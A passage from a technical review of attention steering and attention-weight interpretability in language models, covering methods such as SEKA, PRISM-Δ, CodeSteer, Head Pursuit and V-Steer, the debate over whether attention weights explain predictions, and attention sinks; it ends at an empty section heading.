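PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all have to change the attention scores or weights, so they cannot use fast attention programs such as FlashAttention, which avoid storing the full table of weights. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, that table has about 19 million entries in every head.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* by editing the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any scores. Their method, SEKA, first needs to find out how a key changes when its token becomes relevant. They wrote prompts in which the same passage comes with a question that it answers, with an unrelated question, or with no question. From the keys in these prompts they extracted a set of directions associated with relevance, using a matrix decomposition, and built a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part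 of a vector lying along those directions. Leaving aside a second term of the same form, the edit to a marked token's key and its effect on the score are

$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j, \qquad s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{g\; q_i \cdot (P k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $g$ sets the strength. The boost depends on the query, unlike the constant that InstABoost adds. A position whose query points the same way as the key along the chosen directions will attend to the token more, and a position whose query points the opposite way will attend to it less.

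SEKA edits only the heads whose keys differed by more than a threshold distance between the relevant and the unrelated question. These heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. On Qwen3-8B, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average of 0.55 seconds per prompt. PASTA added 1.03 seconds, and it used 23 more gigabytes of memory when the model processed ten prompts together.

*PRISM-Δ*, by Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), refines SEKA's choice of directions. SEKA can mistakenly pick up directions that are prominent in the keys whether or not the question is relevant. PRISM-Δ decomposes the difference between the relevant and irrelevant conditions, so anything they share cancels. It also replaces the threshold with a continuous weight for each head, so heads with a weak signal still contribute a little. It took 26% longer to run than the unsteered model and needed almost no extra memory.

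The two papers use the same benchmarks and models, so their results can go side by side. The figures are percentages, and the occupation and pronoun tasks are versions of the ones used to test PASTA:

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| CounterFact, Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
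| Occupation, Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Occupation, Gemma3-4B | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Pronouns, Gemma3-4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 89.1 |

On CounterFact, attention steering has a very large effect, far larger than that of putting asterisks around the text. Results on the other tasks are more mixed. On Qwen3-14B, asterisks worked slightly better than SEKA and nearly as well as PRISM-Δ. On most tasks, asterisks had been nearly useless or harmful for LLaMA-7B, so newer models seem to have learned from their training data that asterisks mark emphasis. Attention steering adds little when a model already responds to a well-marked prompt.

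Li and colleagues also ran a version of SEKA with random directions in place of the learned ones. On CounterFact, Qwen3-4B scored 45% without steering, 95% with random directions and 99% with learned ones. The random edits still applied only to the marked tokens, and enlarging part of a key often raises its attention scores. For this model and task, then, marking the right tokens mattered much more than finding the right directions. Gemma3-12B, however, reached only 63% with random directions, against 99% with learned ones. With random directions and no selection of heads, Qwen3-4B's strictest pronoun score fell to 37%, from 91% without steering.

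The best evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen text comes from a test with long prompts. Models tend to find an answer more easily at the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and applied SEKA to a broad stretch in the middle. Accuracy for answers in the middle rose enough to turn the usual dip into a peak. Applying SEKA to all the passages did not have this effect and sometimes made the dip slightly worse. If the edits had improved performance on the task in general, the choice of passages should not have mattered. PASTA, however, usually lowered the models' accuracy in this test.

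Editing keys also reduces fluency. On the occupation task with Qwen3-4B, Ge and colleagues measured a fluency score of 4.64 without steering, 3.68 with SEKA and 4.13 with PRISM-Δ. They also found that editing only the keys raised accuracy from 79.8% to 92.4%, while editing only the values raised it to 82.4% without reducing fluency. This supports the view that where a head attends matters most, at least for picking an occupation out of a biography. However, the comparison covers only two particular edits, and Zeng and colleagues obtained large effects on instruction following by changing values alone.

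The best strength for these methods differs a good deal between models and tasks, so each combination needs its own tuning. For Gemma3-12B on the pronoun task, the best value of $g$ for PRISM-Δ was negative, which complicates the view that these methods work by turning up attention. Because the boost depends on the agreement between query and key, a negative $g$ could still increase attention where the two disagree. The strength setting alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the marked text gained attention.

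### Steering towards the relevant lines of code

In all these experiments, a person or a benchmark decides which text to mark. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding under Obfuscation*, use a program to choose the text. They disguised short Java programs without changing what the programs do, for example by replacing meaningful names with random ones or inserting code that has no effect. A model then had to judge whether a statement about the program's output was true, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

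The CodeSteer system analyses the program to find the parts that both depend on the input and affect the output. It gives each token $j$ a relevance $p_j$ and multiplies the token's attention weight by $(p_j + \varepsilon)^\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. It adjusts the weights only in late layers, in the quarter of heads that already attend most to the relevant tokens, and while the model is writing its answer.

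On one benchmark, disguising the code cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering brought it back to 77.4%. Across four models and two benchmarks, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the lost accuracy. Rong and colleagues also tried telling the model in the prompt to focus on the same tokens. This recovered at most 73% of the loss and lowered accuracy further in three of the eight cases. Steering did better in seven cases and about equally well in the eighth.

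So attention steering can convey something that a prompt conveys poorly, perhaps because models have trouble using a long list of relevant tokens as an instruction. But Rong and colleagues also found that steered models wrote longer reasoning before answering, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the marked code. On much longer programs, of 300 to 600 lines, disguising the code lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 33.9% and steering raised it to 35.8%, but these differences are too small to mean much with only 152 programs.

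### Whether the vocabulary changes

These results make a strong case that attention weights can control input emphasis. The methods keep the prompt's wording fixed, they work in many models, and the long-prompt test shows that the effect depends on which text they steer. The effect is useful only within a limited range, and good prompting can sometimes match it.

These results provide much less evidence about output emphasis. The user always marks tokens already in the prompt, and in the tasks with the most impressive scores, the marked tokens include the answer. On CounterFact, the marked text contains the new answer, so a head that copies what it attends to will make that answer more probable. This is the favourable case for the direct effect, where the token that gains attention is also a good match for the desired word. Marking "judge" would not necessarily make abstract nouns more probable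 as a class.

None of these evaluations measures the kind of vocabulary a model produces, such as how abstract or concrete its words are. The pronoun task counts a class of words, but the instruction names the words to use. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a benchmark with several types of requirement. Steering helped most with format and punctuation, somewhat with topic, style and sentiment, and only slightly with wording. It did not help with requirements to be helpful or supportive.

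The emotion tasks come closest, because a change of tone usually involves a change of words. Guardieiro and colleagues print an answer about art in which the model, strongly steered towards the instruction to sound sad, used many abstract nouns: "the depths of sorrow, the ache of longing, the weight of loss". With weaker steering, it conveyed the same emotion mainly through sighs, sniffles and sobs. This is one answer to one question, and the instruction asked for sadness in both cases, so the example does not establish that more attention produces more abstract language. The classifier scores do not establish it either, because they measured the emotion and not the number of abstract nouns.

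## The view that attention weights are a poor guide to influence

The tokens with the largest attention weights are not necessarily the most influential, even though attention steering can make part of a prompt more influential. Sceptics have questioned the inference from large weights to influence since 2019. The early debate concerned recurrent networks, an older kind of model, and only part of it carries over to transformers. The whole debate is about input emphasis, and none of the experiments below measured whether a model's vocabulary became more abstract or more concrete.

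### Reading a weight and changing it

The claim that an observed attention weight measures how much a token influences the output is easy to confuse with the claim that changing the weight changes the output.

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the start-of-text marker, whose value is zero, and 0.1 to "judge", whose value would add 3 to the logit of "justice" at full attention. The head then adds 0.3 to that logit, all of it from "judge". Someone who measured influence by the weights would wrongly conclude that the marker mattered nine times as much as "judge". If an experimenter raises the attention on "judge" to 0.5, the head adds 1.5. The weights in this head are therefore a poor measure of influence, even though changing them is an effective way to change the output.

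Changing attention weights may not change a head's output. If every token supplied the same value vector, the output would be the same however the head divided its attention. The effect of changing the weights depends on how much the value vectors differ, which explains much of what the early experiments found.

### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied models built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The vector it produces at each word can therefore contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive.

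They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was how far the output moved when they deleted the word. The table gives the average agreement between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where the table gives a range, it covers the values for the two possible answers.

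| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

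For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Attention then agreed with the gradients much better, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the LSTM, which spreads information about each word over its neighbours before the attention layer sees it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion is a gold standard. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which could lower the agreement even if attention picks out the top few words correctly. But the same noise should have reduced the agreement between gradients and deletion, and on most tasks those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

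Next they left the word vectors alone, shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while shifting the output by no more than 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same prediction. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the difference they found was close to the maximum.

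Patients the model classified as having diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights on their records changed the predictions a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternative weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are decisive, so the model has to attend to them.

The shuffling test is more worrying than the search for anyone who wants to control a model through its attention, because even arbitrary rearrangements of the weights often had little effect. The search shows less, because it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave the right answer. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to one probability.

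### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights, which was to pick new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests, again with LSTM classifiers.

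The simplest test is to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. If the model is still about as accurate, the task doesn't need attention, and the fact that other weights also work is little evidence about attention. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.01, and these datasets were dropped from the later tests.

They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable for sentiment in short sentences. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less impressive.

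For the third test, they built a simpler model that processes each word separately and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere. For the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores, and its last four columns are for the simpler model with weights from different sources.

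| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Equal | Its own | From the LSTM | From the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment, short sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment, film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

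The simpler model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. On three of the four tasks, it did much worse with the adversary's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words, which was Jain and Wallace's question.

The adversary's results partly support the sceptics. On film reviews, its attention weights diverged from the original model's by 0.615, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 score stayed at 0.905. On diabetes, a similar divergence reduced F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make people cautious about treating attention weights as the one true explanation of a prediction. They thought the weights could still offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people,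 even where it is not faithful to the model's computation.

### Removing the items with the most attention

A more direct way to check whether large weights mark important items is to remove those items. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with models that sort texts into five or ten classes. The last attention layer weights sentences in some of these models and words in others. The researchers set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the model changed its answer.

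The results partly support using attention weights as a guide to influence. Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. In a recurrent model that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted topic for 9.2% of texts, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence.

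But for 89.6% of the texts, neither removal changed the answer, even though the texts averaged only about six sentences. Redundancy probably explains some of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. The top sentence could then influence the answer even though the model would give the same answer without it.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the model's answer changed, and compared several orders of removal. Removing items in a good order should change the answer after few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but it often lost to ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the decision. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention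 layer, the gradient ranking won on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on.

This result fits the formula for a head's direct effect, in which a token contributes $a_{ij}\,c_j(w)$, the weight times the match. The gradient roughly corresponds to the match and does not include the weight. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone, but most of the useful information was in the gradient. So the size of a weight can be a poor guide to influence even when changing that weight has a predictable effect.

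The comparison between models supports Jain and Wallace's explanation. Recurrent models often kept their answer until Serrano and Smith had removed a large fraction of the words. Models that mixed only a few neighbouring words changed their answer sooner, and models with no mixing changed it sooner still. In the models without mixing, attention weights were generally at least as good a guide as the gradients.

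### How much of this applies to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that most of the debate concerned LSTM text classifiers with a single attention layer. Such a classifier can work without attention, because the LSTM has already combined the words. The paper cites Vashishth and colleagues, who found that giving every word an equal weight made a translation system much worse, while random weights hardly affected text classification. Transformers depend on attention even more, since it is their only means of moving information between tokens. Results from shuffling the weights of an LSTM classifier are therefore weak evidence about language models, and experiments that replace attention patterns in transformers are a better test.

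The problem of mixed information does apply to transformers. Vectors in their later layers also combine several words, so a large weight on the position of "judge" need not mean that the word itself is important. Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which words mattered should use methods designed for this, which follow the whole computation from input to output. One such method is to delete a word and measure how the output changes.

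Grimsley and colleagues object on philosophical grounds that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it in a deep network while keeping everything else the same. This standard is too strict, because the changes in later layers are part of the effect being measured. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes how the field came to rely on interventions. Researchers still use attention maps to form hypotheses, but they test those hypotheses by changing or removing parts of the model.

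### Multiplying the weight by the size of the value

For transformers, the most basic objection to reading weights comes from the arithmetic. What a head takes from token $j$ is the weight times the transformed value, so Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of that product:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed value of length 0.5 scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A token with a weight of 0.3 and a transformed value of length 2 scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it contributes twice as much despite its lower weight.

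The two measures differ most in BERT for the marker that separates two passages of text. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give this marker a very large share of their attention, but that changing this share hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model and found that the marker contributed little, because its transformed value was usually short where its weight was large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

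They also found that BERT plays down common words. The length of a word's transformed value was strongly correlated with its rarity (0.75), with rarer words having longer values, but the word's average attention weight had almost no correlation with how common it was (0.06). A map of BERT's attention weights would therefore miss most of the difference in how the model treats common and rare words.

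Researchers can check weights and products against human judgment in translation, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues took the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest product, as the model's match for each English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with products, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program.

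The measure also has limits. In the layer with the largest contributions, the German word that contributed most usually corresponded to the English word the system had just written. The same layer had an error rate of 83.0% when scored on the word the system was about to write. A large contribution to a head's output therefore does not imply a large influence on the next word. Length also ignores direction, so estimating the effect on a particular word still requires the match $c_j(w)$.

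### Attention sinks as a way of doing nothing

The separator marker in BERT is an early example of an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. If large weights meant large influence, these models would respond mostly to the first token of every prompt.

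The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. For instance, a head that links an object to its owner has nothing to link in a sentence about the weather. Spreading its attention evenly would add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream, whereas attending to a sink with a value close to zero adds almost nothing.

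Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a head which concentrates its attention on one token can do nothing only in this way. Let the sink have at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the attention, let no token's value be longer than $V$, and let the head output have a length of at most $\delta$ (with values and output measured in the same space). The other tokens can then add at most $\epsilon V$ to the output, so the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

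$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.01, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.06.

They also trained a single attention head to copy some tokens and output nothing for others. For the second group, the head consistently learned to attend to a token with a value near zero. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer (a model that treats patches of an image as tokens) with a learned gate that can shrink a head's output directly, the number of do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero. The gate gives the head another way to output nothing, so the sink is no longer necessary. Su and colleagues note that it is still unclear how the values of sink tokens shrink during training.

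Do-nothing sinks are also the clearest example of how reading a weight differs from changing it. Fesser and colleagues found such sinks in trained vision transformers and set the sinks' values to zero. The final vectors hardly changed, so the sinks' content had almost no influence despite their large weights. But when they stopped the heads from attending to the sinks, the final vectors changed a lot.

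Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so if an experimenter removes a sink that has 90% of the attention, the remaining weights grow tenfold. If the sink's value vector was zero, the head's output also becomes ten times as long. The weight on the sink therefore affects how much every other token contributes. An attention steering method that takes attention away from a sink may amplify a head that would otherwise have contributed little, which could be one reason why strong steering damages a model's output.

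### Sinks that carry something

Some tokens that receive a huge share of attention do not have small value vectors. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it also contributes little information. Fesser and colleagues, who define sinks by attention alone, found two clusters of them in DINOv2, a large vision model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the ordinary length. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch of the image, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting the value vector of a broadcasting sink to zero substantially changed the final vectors.

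This is an exception to the idea that sinks do nothing, and some researchers think such sinks collect information from the whole input and pass it on. The evidence from DINOv2 is more mixed. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcasting sink's value with the sink value from a different image, the effect was much smaller than when they inserted an ordinary value. So in the heads they tested, most of what the sink broadcast was the same for every image. Su and colleagues describe similar findings in language models, where the sinks in a head of LLaMA2-7B add almost the same vector at every position. A constant like this can strongly affect the output without giving any part of the prompt more emphasis.

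In a language model, the start-of-text marker comes first and can attend only to itself, so it cannot collect information about the prompt. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let this token attend to everything after it in one layer while the model was processing the prompt. Later tokens could then pick up a summary of the prompt from the position they already attended to most.

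On four sets of questions about images, this raised the average accuracy of four Qwen and Gemma models by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. Once the first token carried information about the prompt, it lost some of its dominance, and later layers attended more to the words and image patches of the prompt. This would be expected if the token had attracted so much attention partly because it carried little information. Changing what a token carries can therefore change how much attention it gets, so an experiment that edits values in an early layer may alter the attention weights in later ones.

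### The part of the weights that reaches the output

Naim and Asher's *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) defends attention weights by separating the part that affects a head's output from the part that cannot. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and adding such a multiple to the weights changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights.

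Infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same head output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. For value vectors of length 128, a common size, this is true of every prompt with at least 130 tokens. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's because it does not depend on a particular trained model.

Naim and Asher solve this by projecting the weights to remove these patterns. They call the result efficient attention. In the example, both sets of weights become one third for each token. Two sets of weights have the same efficient attention if and only if they give the same head output.

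They tested the idea on Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers rather than full transformers, although the algebra applies to both. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged. When the adversary's weights closely reproduced the original predictions, their efficient attention was also fairly similar to that of the original weights. Drastically altering the weights, by replacing every weight $a$ with $1 - a$, considerably changed both the efficient attention and the predictions.

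Efficient attention can be negative, which makes it harder to interpret than ordinary weights. With the same three values, for example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The paper's proof that efficient attention is never negative therefore does not hold in general.

Even without this flaw, the defence leaves much of the sceptics' case about reading weights unanswered. Calculating efficient attention requires the values, so a map of the raw weights does not reveal it. It can also look very different from the raw weights, as in the example, where a head that seemed to favour the middle token has perfectly even efficient attention. Efficient attention also concerns only the output of one head, which later layers may not use.

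The defence is more helpful on the question of changing weights. Many sets of weights give the same output, but attention steering is not restricted to changes that preserve it. Raising the weight on one token leaves a head's output unchanged only if that token supplies exactly what the others already supply on average. In practice, a boost nearly always changes the head's output, but the size of the change cannot be predicted from the original weight alone. Two heads that each give an instruction 1% of their attention can respond very differently to the same boost, depending on what they copy from the instruction.

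## The view that word choice depends on what attention heads carry

Two heads can attend to the same word and still push the model towards different next words, because each copies different information from it. Some researchers therefore treat attention weights as routing and try to explain word choice by the values, the head outputs and their directions in the residual stream. This view mainly concerns output emphasis, although some of the evidence for it concerns input emphasis.

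### Swapping weights and values separately

The most direct way to compare routing with content is to change one and hold the other fixed. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, using prompts that combine a written procedure with a retrieved passage. For example, the procedure might require vegan cooking while the passage is a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Nine models gave valid answers 78% of the time when the passage repeated the procedure's requirements, but 26% when it conflicted with them.

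One experiment ran each task twice in four open-weight models, once with a supportive passage and once with a conflicting one, and then copied parts of the first run into the second. It measured how far the model's preference moved back towards valid answers at a point near the start of the answer. Copying only the values gave 65% to 83% of the improvement from copying the whole attention contribution, while copying only the attention weights gave 8.5% to 15%. When the copying was limited to the retrieved passage, the weights accounted for somewhat more, 26% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Gemma-3-12B.

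This result is about input emphasis because it concerns which of two sources in the prompt determines the answer. It supports the routing view less than the percentages suggest, because the two passages contain different words and copying the values therefore brings in information from a different recipe. The experiment explains why two prompts lead to different answers, but it doesn't show how much steering attention within the conflicting prompt could change the answer.

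### Finding the heads that write one kind of word

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on output emphasis. It compares each head's output with the unembedding vectors $u_w$ to look for heads that specialise in words from one area of meaning, such as colours or countries.

Their method, matching pursuit, approximates a head's outputs one word at a time. It starts with the outputs $r_p$ of one head on many prompts $p$, and picks the word whose vector matches them best overall:

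$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{p} \lvert r_p \cdot u_w \rvert$$

The method then finds the combination of the chosen words' vectors that best fits the head's outputs, subtracts it, and searches the remainder for another word. For a head that mostly writes nationalities, the first word chosen might be "British". The second must then account for part of the outputs that "British" did not, which keeps the method from listing near-copies of one word.

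An older technique, the logit lens, multiplies a single internal vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the words with the highest scores. This amounts to one step of matching pursuit on one example. Basile and colleagues applied both methods to four heads of Mistral-7B, using trivia questions as prompts:

| Head | Matching pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
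| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

To rank heads for a chosen area, matching pursuit was run with only the words from that area, and each head was scored by how much of its variance those words could explain. The quality of the ranking therefore depends on the word list. For Gemma 3, sentiment words that consist of several tokens had to be dropped, because including them tends to select heads that specialise in single letters.

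### Turning those heads up and down

Basile and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a constant $\alpha$. If a head contributes $L(w)$ to the logit of $w$, its direct contribution becomes $\alpha L(w)$. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 is stronger than removing the head, since a head that used to add 1 to the logit of "pink" now subtracts 1.

In Mistral-7B, reversing the 8 heads that ranked highest for country names (0.8% of all heads) noticeably reduced accuracy on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more gradually. Some decline is expected there, because many of these questions also involve countries. Reversing random heads in the same layers had no significant effect, and reversing heads chosen with the logit lens reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question.

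They also tested toxic language, using words from the model's own toxic answers to select the heads. Reversing 32 selected heads reduced the number of toxic answers by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another, according to a classifier. Reversing 32 random heads raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second. Reversing the selected heads also made toxic words that had not been used in the selection rarer, by 28% and 44%, so the heads seem to cover an area of meaning and not just the listed words.

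The clearest results come from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that writes captions for photographs. The table shows how often each kind of word appeared in its captions, relative to a rate of 1 before any edit. The figures for random heads are medians over ten draws.

| Edit and choice of heads | Colours | Sentiments | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads reversed, matching pursuit | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
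| 16 heads reversed, logit lens | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 16 heads reversed, random | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| 32 heads multiplied by 5, matching pursuit | 2.44 | 4.57 | 1.61 |
| 32 heads multiplied by 5, logit lens | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 32 heads multiplied by 5, random | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

Reversing 16 heads removed 82% of the colour words and 90% of the sentiment and quantity words. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 increased all three kinds by more than 60%. The captions stayed fairly good, keeping at least 83% of their original score for agreement with human captions in all six tests.

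One original caption described a small dachshund in a pink sweater. Reversing the colour heads changed the pink sweater to "a sweater", and multiplying 16 colour heads by 5 changed the caption to "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater". But adding more words of one kind does not necessarily improve a description. Turning up the quantity heads changed "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes", and at least one of these captions must have miscounted the people.

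The effect also grew with the size of the edit. As $\alpha$ rose from 2 to 8 in 32 colour heads, colour words became steadily more common and caption quality slowly declined. Editing more heads had a less predictable effect. Multiplying 8 colour heads by 5 raised colour words to 1.53 times the original rate, but multiplying 16 raised them to only 1.39 times. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have fewer heads, editing 8 was usually more effective than editing 16 or 32.

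All this is strong evidence that a small set of heads can control output emphasis, but not that attention weights do. The edit rescales a head's output after the head has combined the values, and doesn't change that head's attention weights. Changing the weights usually couldn't have the same effect, because it only changes the mixture of what the attended tokens supply, and multiplying the output by −1 or 5 will often take it outside the range of possible mixtures. Attention weights in later layers may change in response, and Basile and colleagues note that their edits have such indirect effects. They did not try changing the colour heads' attention weights, which would have tested the role of the weights directly.

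### Scaling values when two instructions conflict

V-Steer, the method Zeng and colleagues used on conflicting instructions, also leaves attention weights unchanged. In one prompt where the model wrongly followed the user's instruction instead of the system's, they found that its attention was concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in later layers. But they saw drawbacks to correcting this by changing the weights, because extra attention to one instruction leaves less for the rest of the prompt, including the task, and because attention steering is slow.

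V-Steer works on the values that the model stores while it reads the prompt. In the heads that favour the user's instruction, it normally multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. It makes this edit once, before the model starts to write. Zeng and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

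| Method | System instruction followed |
|---|---|
| No steering | below 18% |
| A sentence telling the model it must always obey | at most 32% |
| Attention steering | 58–79% |
| V-Steer | 70–92% |

Attention steering did worse than V-Steer in every setting, even though the researchers tuned both the same way. It also took 24.7 milliseconds per token in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10.4 for V-Steer and 10.3 without steering.

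Choosing the right heads helped but was not essential. Editing a random half of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B still gave 59% to 69%, although the model repeated itself more often. A cruder version of V-Steer, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. With milder suppression, the model scored 64.2% on that test and followed the system instruction 61% of the time.

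These results are about input emphasis, and they fit the routing view less well than they first appear to. Multiplying a value by $m$ has the same effect on the head output as multiplying its attention weight by $m$ without rescaling the others:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(m_j v_j) = \sum_j (a_{ij} m_j)\, v_j$$

Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the system instruction, 0.6 to the user's instruction and 0.3 to the rest. V-Steer changes these to effective weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, which sum to 0.80. Attention steering with the same multipliers would divide each by 0.80, giving weights of about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The two head outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length. So V-Steer, like attention steering, changes how much information a head takes from each instruction, but not what kind.

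Its advantage must therefore come from other differences, such as output length. It may also come from the fact that several heads in these models share one set of values, so editing the values for one head also affects the others that share them.

V-Steer may sometimes change output emphasis as well. In one example, the system instruction was to use technical language, and the user's instruction was to use simple language. After the edit, technical words became more likely to come next, and the answer became more scientific. The instruction itself described the vocabulary, as in the emotion tests of attention steering.

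### What head outputs encode

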